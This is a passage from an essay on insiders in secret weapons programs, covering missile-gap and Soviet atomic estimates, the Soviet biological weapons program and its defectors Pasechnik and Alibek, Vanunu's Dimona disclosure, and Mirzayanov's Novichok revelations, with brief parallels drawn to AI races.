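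After the war, mirror-imaging led the Americans to make the opposite mistake and underestimate a rival. Houghton finds that many estimates of the Soviet atomic program drew on American and German experience and no information from the Soviet Union. The consensus was that the Soviets could not have a bomb before 1953, but they tested one in August 1949. The Franck committee had done better in 1945 by reasoning from the physics and the likely supply of uranium. Because officials thought they had years to spare, they did not hurry to rebuild the intelligence service that might have proved them wrong. Heisenberg had also judged others by himself when he wrongly assumed that nobody could produce pure uranium-235 because he could not see how to do it.

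Budgets may have affected the missile forecasts. The Air Force, which ran America's bombers and ICBMs, gave the highest numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. For mid-1963, the Air Force predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs and the other two services predicted 200. Even in September 1961, the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented from the new estimate and maintained that about 50 were already in place. This pattern is suspicious but does not prove dishonesty. The intelligence chief cited the early availability and good test record of the first Soviet ICBM, and the Army and Navy's figure of 50 was also too high.

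Secrecy allowed these mistakes to last. The 1961 estimate was classified above Top Secret, so many people who had built their careers on the missile gap could not read the evidence against it. Ellsberg later said that his security clearances had been his "undoing", because they gave him access to secret forecasts that he trusted too much.

### Did experts join races that did not exist?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk, argued in 2022 that the brilliant, well-meaning scientists of the 1940s and analysts of the 1950s wrongly believed they were racing a totalitarian state. He thinks their main effect was to bring dangerous weapons forward, by perhaps a decade for the atomic bomb and five years for the ICBM. A bomb that arrived after Stalin's death in 1953 might have been easier to control. He gives two other examples of the same mistake. During the supposed bomber gap, the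 United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers, while the Soviet Union never had more than 93 of the feared M-4. The Soviet biological weapons program was based on the assumption that the United States was secretly cheating too. He worries that AI researchers will make the same mistake about China.

His dates for what would have happened otherwise are guesses, but Wellerstein's view that the American effort was the exception gives them some support. If that effort had been delayed by a few months, the United States would have had no atomic bombs ready before the war ended.

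One reply is that the scientists who started the project were right to be afraid. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940. The chance was small, but nobody in Britain or America could have known then that Germany would not take it. Belfield accepts that joining the project was arguably the right decision on the evidence available. His criticism therefore applies more strongly to people who stayed without checking again on the German program.

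Belfield also chose cases in which the fear turned out to be false. He acknowledges counterexamples, including the Soviet atomic bomb, which came sooner than expected. Nobody has compiled a complete list of suspected rival programs and counted how many were real, and people remember the false alarms partly because they were embarrassing. Belfield's cases show that experts with secret information can be badly wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often "they will" is true.

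A third reply is that even a small chance of a Nazi monopoly justified building the bomb. In the earlier example with invented losses, if our decision had no effect on the rival, building was the better choice when the chance of a rival bomb was above about 14 percent. That assumption fits Germany, which did not know about the Manhattan Project. If the loss from a rival's monopoly is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to about 1 percent. This is a strong argument for starting in 1941. But it would justify a weapons program against almost any hostile state, and it ignores small chances of disaster from our own program. It also stopped applying to Germany after Strasbourg, when the chance of a German bomb before the end of the war was far below 1 percent.

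### What could a scientist have checked?

Rotblat judged from the size of the American effort that Germany could not keep up. He was right about uranium. By Popp and colleagues' figures, the uranium works at Oak Ridge cost as much as three V-2 programs, but the plutonium works at Hanford cost only half as much as one, and Germany did manage to build the V-2. Groves thought plutonium was Germany's best route, especially if it used forced labor and ignored safety. Someone who knew only the overall cost of the Manhattan Project could easily have been too confident that Germany could not keep up.

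A physicist could have learned more from the German journals by looking up the twenty or so people a German bomb project would have needed and seeing what they were working on. Peierls did this without spies. Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never did it systematically.

Ellsberg and his colleagues had less evidence, because only secret intelligence could show how many missiles the Soviets had. But they could have compared old forecasts with what had happened since. They could also have asked why, in 1960, the Air Force expected four times as many Soviet missiles as the Army and Navy did, when all three had access to secret intelligence.

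None of these checks would have proved that the rival was harmless, and a cautious scientist might reasonably have kept working after making them. But insiders sometimes had evidence closer at hand than they realized. On 4 March 1944 Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wrote to Groves's intelligence staff about a new German paper on uranium. He warned that the Germans might be feigning the ignorance of a decisive point that the paper showed. If the ignorance was genuine, the Germans were very far behind, and Oppenheimer had seen a sign of it nine months before Strasbourg.

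## How did Soviet scientists justify a secret program that broke a treaty?

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and spent the next two decades secretly building the largest biological weapons program in history. This is the closest precedent for a government agreeing to limit AI and running a covert program anyway. The United States had given up its biological weapons, but the KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the program that the Americans were cheating too.

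### A treaty without inspectors

Biological weapons spread disease using bacteria, viruses or toxins from living things. President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would end its program, and the country had destroyed its stocks by 1972. Britain, which had also given up its program, proposed a treaty. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains that the British draft banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The final treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons. It came into force in March 1975.

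The convention had no inspectors, so neither side could check on the other. Weapons plants were also fairly easy to disguise as vaccine factories, because both can use the same fermenters.

The Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a huge expansion of the Soviet program at the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty's signing. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an agency that officially made drugs and vaccines. Milton Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 sites across Biopreparat and three ministries, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Ken Alibek became Biopreparat's second-in-command in 1988 and later defected. His memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), puts the program's staff at more than 60,000 in the late 1980s, about half of them in Biopreparat. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas give a similar total of 65,000 in their 2012 history, according to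 a review of the book titled *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

### Why the program grew

Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to persuade Soviet leaders to expand the program, probably cared more about genetics than about weapons. Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes Ovchinnikov as playing "the military card" to get money for the new science of genetic engineering. He could warn officials that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make deadlier germs. He is said, perhaps wrongly, to have remarked that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

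His main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program and had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons made it pointless. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told them that the Americans had merely moved their program into companies and universities. The Biopreparat scientist Igor Domaradsky, whose memoir Zilinskas quotes, called Smirnov "our apologist for biological warfare".

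Domaradsky also recalled that the program had achieved so little by the late 1960s that military commanders considered closing it. The United States had biological weapons at that time, and in August 1967 Soviet leaders had issued a secret decree calling for a program to match. But the great expansion came only after the United States had ended its own program. Soviet leaders may not have believed Nixon, but the promise of genetic engineering and the ambitions of Ovchinnikov and Smirnov explain the timing better than the American threat does.

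### What scientists heard about the Americans

Alibek was a 25-year-old army doctor when he arrived in 1975 at Omutninsk, a weapons plant disguised as a pesticide factory. A KGB officer told him that the United States had signed the international treaty banning biological weapons too, but that "we believe that the Americans are lying". Alibek said he believed it too. The conversation lasted five minutes, and he wrote that no official ever raised a question of ethics with him again. All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended similar KGB briefings, though some had found them a crude appeal to patriotism.

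The claim was easy to believe for someone who had learned since childhood that the capitalist world wanted to destroy his country. The Soviet government had also been accusing the United States of germ warfare since 1949, charges that Leitenberg calls fabrications. Alibek believed there was an American program, but he still had doubts about his work. Vladimir Rumyantsev, a friend who had trained with him, asked how they could do such work when they were doctors, and Alibek was asking himself the same question. After about four months, Alibek got his father, a wounded war veteran, to ask the defense minister to reassign him. The minister replied that the country could not spare Alibek.

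Alibek felt trapped at first, and then flattered. He also enjoyed the laboratory work, but could not reconcile that pleasure with knowing that his results might kill people. By his own account, the minister's letter and the work itself kept him there more than fear of the Americans did.

Even if a scientist was sure the Americans were cheating, that only partly justified the program. The Soviet weapons were secret, so they could not deter an American attack. They also seem to have been meant largely for other countries. Many of the scientists interviewed by Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought the target would be China, and Leitenberg writes that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. But Alibek describes a 1988 meeting to plan loading anthrax onto long-range missiles aimed at American cities, and says the Soviets had already adapted an earlier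 type of missile. Leitenberg found no evidence that they ever had such a warhead. Alibek became a biodefense consultant in America and wrote his book partly to warn that the country's defenses were inadequate, so he had some reason to stress the danger.

It is not clear how many Soviet officials believed what the KGB was telling the scientists. Zilinskas is certain that the heads of the intelligence services had seen enough to know the truth. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never found a site where the supposed American work was going on.

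### Did American deception feed the belief?

The United States helped create the false impression. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they also used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological program. According to Leitenberg, other American agencies knew nothing about this. The CIA and the National Security Council found out early in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, an article on the deception, the former intelligence analyst Garthoff (2000) asked whether the Americans had been "a little too clever".

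We know much less about what the deception achieved. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as saying it may have led to the "massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. But in testimony to Congress two years later, Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior weapons scientists, and he found no mention of it in the Central Committee papers he had obtained.

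Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so what is missing from them is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. The records of that decision are still secret. The false messages continued until about six months before the Central Committee acted, so they could have had some influence. They might also have led the Soviets to make more anthrax without being the reason for the whole program. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had their own reasons for wanting the expansion, so it would probably have gone ahead without the messages. But the deception could have made the KGB's briefings more sincere, because an officer who had read the double agent's reports had real grounds for saying the Americans were lying.

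### Pasechnik tells the British

Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad that developed better ways to process germs for weapons, including a mill that ground them into fine powder with a blast of air. In October 1989 he defected during a trip to Paris to look at laboratory equipment. Alibek, who had approved the trip, wrote that nobody had defected from Biopreparat before.

Pasechnik explained in an interview with the journalist Mark Urban that he felt "disgust" at his work, which included developing antibiotic-resistant plague, and wanted to "help stop the programme" (Urban, 1993, *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*). Neither reason depended on what the Americans were doing. Alibek remembered a more personal conversation some months earlier, in which Pasechnik said that he was 51, did not know whether he had accomplished what he wanted, and would soon have to retire. He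 may well have been both disgusted and disappointed.

Pasechnik also told Urban that he learned only after defecting that the program broke a treaty. This is hard to reconcile with the briefing Alibek describes, in which the KGB explained the treaty to new recruits. Biopreparat may have told its civilian directors less, or Pasechnik may not have wanted to admit that he had knowingly helped break international law. Alibek and Urban also differ on where he defected. Urban says it was during a business trip to Britain.

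Western governments had suspected the Soviets since a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. In PBS Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, one of the British officials who debriefed Pasechnik said they already knew "quite a lot of the bones" of the program but had few details about the weapons. Pasechnik convinced them the program was strategic, meaning the Soviets could use diseases such as plague and smallpox against whole populations.

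The American and British ambassadors protested to Moscow in the spring of 1990. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions over the following year or so when Western leaders and officials pressed the Soviets to close the program. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers prove that he knew about it. In January 1991 an American and British team visited four sites. Davis remembered a steel test chamber with a badly dented door. He thought the dents came from explosive tests, but his hosts said workmen had made them with a hammer while fitting the door.

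Pasechnik's disclosure did not stop the program quickly. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Biopreparat removed the secret weapons work from his institute and that Soviet leaders debated how to keep up the deception. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed and banned it, but Britain and the United States believed that parts of it were still running that September. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, Russia still had not opened its three main military laboratories to outsiders. Even so, Pasechnik had given Britain and the United States enough evidence to confront Moscow and get inspectors into the country. Neither government responded by starting a new biological weapons program, the danger an insider might have feared.

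### Alibek sees the American sites

The Soviets demanded to see American laboratories in return, and Alibek was in the delegation that arrived in Washington on 11 December 1991. Before they left Moscow, a military intelligence officer had shown them suspicious buildings in satellite photographs of the four sites they would visit. One was a round structure at Fort Detrick in Maryland that looked like a chamber for testing weapons. The delegation found a pile of gray powder inside. Their hosts said it was salt for icy roads, and a Soviet colonel tasted it and agreed.

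Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, compared with two thousand in the Soviet program. At Pine Bluff, a former weapons plant in Arkansas, Alibek found a dusty notebook with entries from 1973. Another colonel stopped the delegation's bus to climb a water tower and check that it was one. By then Alibek was convinced that the Americans had no program, as was Lev Sandakchiev, who ran a Soviet laboratory that worked on smallpox. The military officers disagreed, though they had seen the same buildings.

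Their superiors did not want to hear that the Americans had stopped. According to the memoir, Yury Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, had told one delegate to come back with evidence of American weapons. In the PBS Frontline interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, which uses his original name, Alibek instead recalled a general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, threatening to fire subordinates who found none. Both men could have done so. Kalinin and a colleague then sent the Kremlin the delegation's report with an attached summary, which claimed the visit had proved that the American program still existed. Alibek left the army in January 1992 and Biopreparat soon afterwards.

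He told Frontline that he had "strongly believed" the American program existed until he saw the abandoned buildings. The memoir suggests that he had already turned against the Soviet program. Before the trip he had lobbied to close it, and his letter of resignation from the army had been in Kalinin's safe since the failed coup against Gorbachev in August. He also recalled being "dismissive" of American efforts until shortly before he left. The visit probably removed his last reason for staying in a program he had come to dislike.

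Alibek did not disclose anything at first. He went to work for a Kazakh bank, noticed someone was listening to his phone calls, and turned down an offer to run a biological weapons program for newly independent Kazakhstan. A friend in the KGB then told him he would never get permission to leave Russia with his family. Alibek sent a message to an American official he had met on the tour and escaped with his wife and children that autumn. He spent most weekday mornings of the next year answering questions from American officials. By then he thought his real betrayal had been breaking his oath as a doctor.

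| | Pasechnik | Alibek |
|---|---|---|
| Left the program | October 1989, on a trip abroad | Early 1992, by resigning |
| Disclosed | Immediately, to the British | Months later, to the Americans |
| American program | Not among his stated reasons | Believed in it, then saw the sites |
| Reasons he gave | Disgust, and a wish to stop the work | The false report, surveillance and his medical oath |

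Pasechnik disclosed the program without seeing any proof that the Americans had stopped, while Alibek had that proof and still said nothing to outsiders for most of a year. Good information about a rival can remove one reason for staying silent, but an insider may have others.

### Why did so few people speak out?

If each of Biopreparat's 30,000 employees had been 1 percent likely to expose it, about 300 would have done so. Only Pasechnik is known to have exposed it in the agency's first sixteen years.

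Many of the others could not have disclosed anything because they did not know what they were working on. Factory workers at Omutninsk thought they were making pesticides. Davis suspected that some people he met on the 1991 inspection had never heard of the Biological Weapons Convention. The senior scientists did know what the program was for, so ignorance does not explain their silence.

The scientists had good reason to be afraid. After Pasechnik defected, Alibek attended a meeting where a Biopreparat official proposed killing him. A KGB colonel ended the discussion, which Alibek took to mean that the KGB needed no advice from amateurs. Defectors also had to think about the people they would leave behind. Pasechnik's wife was waiting at the airport in Moscow when he failed to arrive.

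Senior staff also had a lot to lose by leaving. Alibek earned as much as a government minister and had a driver and bodyguards. Pasechnik told Urban that many of his colleagues were cynical about the work and saw no reason to change because it paid so well. These colleagues had little need of an American threat to justify staying.

It was also hard to find anyone to tell. The convention had no inspectors to write to, and telling a foreign government usually meant getting abroad first. At least one Soviet diplomat, Nikita Smidovich, wanted the truth. At a meeting on American complaints, he asked what was really happening at Omutninsk, and Alibek told him the plant there made biopesticides. Smidovich said he was not stupid, but Alibek and his colleagues kept lying to him.

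More scientists told their stories after the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991. Some defected, while others stayed in Russia and published memoirs or gave interviews. Talking had become less dangerous, and they now had people to talk to. The state they had sworn to serve had also disappeared, which may have freed some of them from a sense of duty. New evidence about the rival probably didn't prompt them to talk, since few of them had toured the American sites. This suggests that fear and isolation did more than the rival argument to keep scientists who knew about the program quiet. The argument may have mattered more at the start, when it gave recruits like Alibek a reason to see the work as defense rather than something to expose.

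### Would seeing the facts have helped?

Soviet officials had a chance to check the claim about America nineteen years before Alibek's trip. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a group of four to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers. The conversion had hardly begun, and the buildings looked much as the Army had left them. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial, and the Soviet expansion went ahead.

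The 1991 delegation was better able to judge what it saw. Its members chose which buildings to enter, and some of them had built weapons plants. Alibek recognized the waste tanks at Pine Bluff because his own plants had similar ones, and he could tell from the dust and cracked insulation that nobody was using them. But the officers who doubted him had a point, since visiting four sites could not rule out activity elsewhere. Alibek told Frontline that he was persuaded partly because he knew Soviet intelligence had no other sites to suggest. Most of the 60,000 people in the program did not know that, and the Kremlin received an official summary of the trip that stated the opposite of what he had found.

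## Why did Mordechai Vanunu disclose when his colleagues did not?

In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu told a British newspaper about the secret plant where Israel makes nuclear weapons, and gave it photographs he had taken inside. He had worked there as a technician for nine years. As far as anyone knows, none of his colleagues has done the same. Pasechnik and Alibek, who exposed the Soviet biological weapons program, went to foreign governments rather than the press. Unlike them, Vanunu had no treaty violation to report, because Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

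### A technician at Dimona

Vanunu came from a Moroccan Jewish family that moved to Israel in 1963, when he was ten. He served in the army, dropped out of a physics degree, and in 1976 took a well-paid job at the Negev Nuclear Research Center, near Dimona. He signed a contract that forbade him to disclose secrets. He did much of his work in Machon 2, an underground plant that separated plutonium from the reactor's used fuel.

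Vanunu began studying at Ben-Gurion University in 1979, and his politics moved to the left. He opposed Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982, and when the army called him up he would do only kitchen duty. He campaigned for equal rights for Arab citizens, and in 1984 he formed a political group with five Arab and four Jewish students. *40 years later* (Hall, 2026) reports that Dimona's security office questioned him three times in 1984, once after a trip to France. His security file mentioned "left-wing and pro-Arab beliefs".

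Early in 1985 the center laid him off, and his union won him his job back. That September he smuggled in a camera and took about sixty photographs on two consecutive nights, including some of a control room and of models of bomb parts. He left for good on 27 October, after his superiors repeatedly tried to move him to less sensitive work. His reference letter described his departure as a layoff, which may be why The Sunday Times' *Revealed* (1986) reported that Dimona had made him redundant along with 180 other workers.

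### From Sydney to Rome

Vanunu left Israel in January 1986 with his notes and photographs. He traveled through Asia to Sydney, where he washed dishes and drove a taxi. In July he converted to Christianity. He met Oscar Guerrero, a Colombian freelance journalist, who persuaded him to sell his story and said it could be worth up to $1 million. Newsweek was not interested, but The Sunday Times sent a reporter, Peter Hounam, to Sydney.

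The newspaper had published forged diaries of Adolf Hitler three years earlier and feared another hoax. Hounam questioned Vanunu for nearly two weeks in Sydney, then took him to London for nearly three more. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, interviewed Vanunu to look for scientific errors. Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, studied the photographs and a transcript. Both men believed Vanunu. Another reporter found people in Israel who confirmed that he had worked at Dimona. When journalists showed the Israeli embassy some of the photographs, it dismissed him as a minor technician.

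Vanunu grew tired of waiting and began to go out alone. He met an agent of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, who called herself Cindy and posed as an American tourist. On 30 September he flew with her to Rome, where Mossad agents drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel.

Hounam's *Mordechai Vanunu* describes an editorial meeting on 4 October at which several executives wanted to delay or drop the story because Vanunu, the only witness, had vanished. The paper's senior political columnist thought the story was probably a hoax. Hounam replied that someone had probably kidnapped Vanunu and that this made the story stronger. The editor, Andrew Neil, published it the next day.

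### Prison and after

Israel did not admit that it was holding Vanunu until November. To tell reporters how he had got to Israel, he wrote a message on his palm and pressed it against the window of the van taking him to court. The court tried him in secret, convicted him of treason and espionage, and in March 1988 sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He spent more than 11 of those years in solitary confinement. Shabtai Shavit, a former Mossad director, said in 2004 that officials had considered killing Vanunu.

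Vanunu left prison on 21 April 2004, but the government forbade him to leave the country or to speak to foreigners without permission. He may not go within 500 meters of an airport or 90 meters of a foreign embassy. Human Rights Watch (2004) objected that restricting a man who had served his sentence violated due process. He gave interviews to foreign journalists anyway, and in 2010 he went back to prison for three months. He married a Norwegian professor in 2015, but Israel has not let him join her in Norway.

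Israeli judges have repeatedly accepted the government's claim that Vanunu still has secrets to tell. In one ruling, reported in The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel*, they also found that he wanted to reveal them. His knowledge of the plant dates from 1985. In a letter reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Israel Should Allow Vanunu to Emigrate*, federation president Charles Ferguson and Frank von Hippel of Princeton University conceded that he had broken Israeli law but argued that he should be allowed to leave. The latest renewal Hall mentions of the restrictions was in July 2024, and in September 2026 she wrote that he was still not free to leave.

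### How many warheads?

The scientists whom The Sunday Times consulted calculated that Israel had built 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, about ten times earlier estimates. They relied on Vanunu's evidence that Dimona produced 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs.

Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, checked his evidence against a computer model of the reactor. They write that experts broadly agree his information was genuine, but they think the figure of 40 kilograms is most likely wrong. It comes from his count of plutonium "buttons", the lumps of finished metal. The plant made nine a week, each weighing 130 grams, for about 34.6 weeks a year:

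9 × 0.13 kg × 34.6 ≈ 40 kg

Vanunu also reported how fast liquid flowed through the plant, and those numbers imply about half as much. The flow was 20.9 liters an hour, with about 0.175 grams of plutonium in each liter, and the plant ran day and night for about 242 days a year:

0.175 g × 20.9 × 24 × 242 ≈ 21,200 g, or about 21 kg

Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin prefer the lower figure because making 40 kilograms would have required an impractically powerful reactor. They suggest that some buttons contained plutonium recycled from older weapons. Vanunu would not have known this, so he could have counted the buttons correctly and still told the newspaper that Israel was making more new plutonium than it was.

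Their estimates add up to about 390 kilograms by the end of 1986, enough for 78 weapons at 5 kilograms each, or about 97 at the newspaper's 4 kilograms. The real arsenal was probably a little below the bottom of the newspaper's range, and smaller still if some plutonium never went into weapons. *Israeli nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2024) puts the stockpile at around 90 warheads in January 2024, though it notes that some analysts have suggested as many as 300. *Israel's Nuclear Inventory* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2025) also gives 90, and says Israel has produced enough plutonium for 100 to 200.

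Vanunu also described the production of tritium and lithium-6, which can make bombs more powerful. The newspaper concluded that Israel had almost certainly begun to make thermonuclear weapons. His evidence for this was weaker because he had worked on materials, not on assembling weapons.

### Survival among hostile neighbors

The Israeli form of the rival argument is that hostile neighbors could destroy the country with ordinary armies, so Israel must be able to threaten them with destruction in return. Unlike the argument about a German bomb, it does not depend on a rival having a nuclear program.

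The political scientist Gerald Steinberg makes this case in JCFA's *The Vanunu Myths and Israeli Deterrence Policy* (2004). Israel is too small to absorb a surprise attack and then strike back, and its neighbors have attacked it together before. He writes that people credit the nuclear deterrent with limiting the Egyptian and Syrian attack in 1973, helping to persuade Egypt to make peace, and stopping Iraq from putting chemical warheads on the missiles it fired at Israel in 1991. These claims are hard to check because nobody knows what those governments would have done without the deterrent. Egypt and Syria also attacked in 1973 even though many people already suspected that Israel had the bomb.

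This argument lasts longer than the one that brought Rotblat to Los Alamos, because hostility to Israel has no obvious end point comparable to Germany's surrender. Learning that no neighbor was close to a bomb would not refute it either. Steinberg says Israel could consider giving up its weapons once the threat to its survival had ended. His argument is therefore conditional, although someone who wanted to keep the weapons could always find a remaining threat.

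The argument also leaves open how many weapons are enough. A person could think Israel needed a few bombs as a last resort and still object to a hundred, or to hydrogen bombs.

A weapon cannot deter anyone who does not know about it, so it is harder to see why survival requires secrecy. Israel follows a policy of ambiguity, neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. Steinberg argues that its enemies could infer the danger without an announcement, and that staying silent avoided a regional arms race and reduced friction with the United States. American law forbids military aid to countries that acquire nuclear weapons illicitly, so an open admission could have cost Israel that aid.

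Hounam told the court that Vanunu had not weakened Israel militarily and had arguably strengthened it. Steinberg agrees that Vanunu revealed few real secrets, but thinks the publicity helped Egypt and others press Israel to disarm. If the main damage was diplomatic, the need to deter an attack gave insiders little reason to hide the weapons' existence.

### Why did his colleagues keep quiet?

Nobody seems to have published a survey of Dimona's staff, so the best evidence concerns Israelis in general. MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) cites a poll from about 1976 in which 62 percent of Israelis were convinced that the country had the bomb, and 77 percent thought it should get one if it didn't already have one. Dawn's *Whistleblower Vanunu loses bid to leave Israel*, a 2004 news report, says most Israelis saw Vanunu as a traitor and the bomb as insurance against another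 Holocaust.

Dimona's security officers screened recruits, so its workers were probably at least as supportive of Israeli nuclear weapons as the public was. If so, most of them had no wish to expose the weapons and did not need the rival argument to silence their doubts.

Anyone who had doubts had few places to raise them. Parliament and the public knew little about the work, and Hounam thinks any action Vanunu took inside Israel would have led to his arrest. Kristensen and Korda (2022) write that his punishment has had a "chilling effect" on others who know about the program. That may explain why others have stayed silent since 1986, but the program had already run for about thirty years without a disclosure like his.

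Steinberg says that Vanunu is the only one of the many Israelis involved in the nuclear program since the 1950s to have gone public. He mentions one partial exception, Yitzhak Yaakov, a brigadier general whom Israel tried for attempting to publicize his own part in developing the deterrent, but he regards that case as very different.

### What moved Vanunu?

People who worked with Vanunu in 1986 thought he acted from conscience. Hounam wrote in *Mordechai Vanunu* (Eurozine, 2004) that the number and sophistication of the weapons had alarmed Vanunu, and that it made matters worse that Israel's public and parliament did not know about them. Amnesty International (2016) quotes Barnaby's impression that "he seemed to be acting ideologically".

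Hounam doubts that Vanunu would have spoken out if Dimona had been making only a handful of bombs to deter an attack. On this account, Vanunu accepted part of the Israeli argument but thought the arsenal was larger than deterrence required. By 2004 he had gone further, saying in an interrogation shortly before his release that there was no need for a Jewish state. He may have reached that view in prison, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in 1985.

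Other people thought Vanunu no longer felt he belonged in Israel. Ze'ev Tzahor, who taught at Ben-Gurion University, said Vanunu "projected a deep sense of deprivation" and believed that Jews of European origin kept Jews from the Middle East and North Africa from advancing. Vanunu also felt that Dimona's managers looked down on him for being Moroccan. At the trial, the prosecution treated his conversion to Christianity as a sign that he had turned against his family and his country. But he converted about ten months after taking the photographs, so it cannot explain why he took them.

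A grievance against his employer fits the dates better. Dimona had questioned him repeatedly and laid him off once before he brought in the camera. But by the newspaper's count, 180 other people lost their jobs there in late 1985, and none of them is known for talking to a reporter. The comparison is rough because many of them may never have been inside Machon 2.

Steinberg emphasizes money, writing that Vanunu "sold information to journalists" and that The Sunday Times negotiated a substantial payment. Vanunu wrote in letters that he meant to share the money with his church. The prospect of payment may well have helped Guerrero persuade him, but Vanunu had taken the photographs months before they met. He also turned down a chance of parole because he would not promise to keep quiet about Dimona, and he risked prison again by giving interviews after 2004. Money was therefore probably not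 his main motive.

Vanunu left Israel in early 1986 with the evidence in his luggage and spent months traveling before he talked to a newspaper, so conscience alone does not easily explain his behavior then either. The most likely explanation is that he had lost faith in Dimona and the government by the time he took the photographs, but had no firm plan for them until Guerrero offered one. His conduct since then is strong evidence that he believed in what he had done.

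A person's motives do not determine whether a disclosure is right. Steinberg's more serious objection is that elected governments had chosen the policy, broken no law, and kept the support of most voters, so one technician had no right to overrule them. Hounam replies that the public had never approved an arsenal it did not know about. The poll from the 1970s partly supports both. Most Israelis wanted the bomb, but they could not have had an opinion about the size of an arsenal that the government hid from them.

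### What the disclosure changed

Israel went on making nuclear weapons and still refuses to confirm that it has any. Satellite pictures showed the Dimona reactor running in 2021. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin think Israel may have cut its plutonium production as early as 1987, but they suggest it did so because it had enough. Hounam writes that Vanunu hoped to help the peace process and start a public debate in Israel, but it is hard to point to any progress toward peace that came from his disclosure.

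Vanunu gave the public much better evidence than it had before. Earlier reports had no identifiable source, according to the abstract of *Israel's nuclear ambiguity*. Researchers still use his figures because the Israeli government has published none of its own.

### Vil Mirzayanov and the Russian nerve agents

Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist, worked for 26 years at the Moscow institute that developed the Soviet Union's chemical weapons. He headed the department that protected the institute from foreign spies and had to check that no traces that could reveal its work escaped. He found dangerous chemicals outside the buildings at many times the safe level. Meanwhile, the institute had developed a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok.

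The rival argument had once been partly true here. The United States began producing a new type of nerve gas shell in 1987 but stopped in 1990, when it and the Soviet Union agreed to end production and destroy most of their stocks. Soviet work on new agents continued, and in 1991 the institute's director shared a Lenin Prize for this work, one of the state's highest honors.

Mirzayanov first described the work in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991. The article attracted little attention, and the institute fired him. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published a second article in the weekly *Moscow News*. Negotiators had just finished the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and the two men accused Russia's generals of developing a new chemical weapon while promising to disarm.

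The security service arrested Mirzayanov that October. To convict him of revealing state secrets, prosecutors had to treat what he had written as true, so the case helped confirm it. Scientists abroad campaigned for him, and he refused to cooperate with a closed trial. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 1994, and he later moved to the United States.

Despite Mirzayanov's disclosure in 1992, the Novichok agents were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals for declaration and inspection when it took effect in 1997, although the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Its members added them in 2019, a year after attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Mirzayanov had withheld the formulas in 1992 but published them in a memoir in 2008, which was riskier because other people could try to make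 the chemicals.

### What the two men shared

Vanunu and Mirzayanov both had unusual access. Vanunu worked inside the plutonium plant, often at night, and Mirzayanov's job was to know what foreign spies might find. Both had also grown distant from their institutions. Vanunu had left Dimona before he spoke to anyone. Mirzayanov still had his job when he published his first article but had lost it by the time he published his second.

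Neither man accepted the official reason for secrecy. Vanunu did not think that Israel's survival justified what he saw at Dimona, and Mirzayanov thought the generals were using talk of disarmament to hide new weapons. The evidence that troubled them was about their own side, so they could reach these conclusions without new intelligence about a rival.

Vanunu and Mirzayanov met very different fates, probably more because of their governments than because of anything either man did. Israel was a stable state with broad public support for its nuclear policy. Mirzayanov published as the Soviet Union was collapsing, when Russian newspapers had become much freer and the new government wanted good relations with the West.

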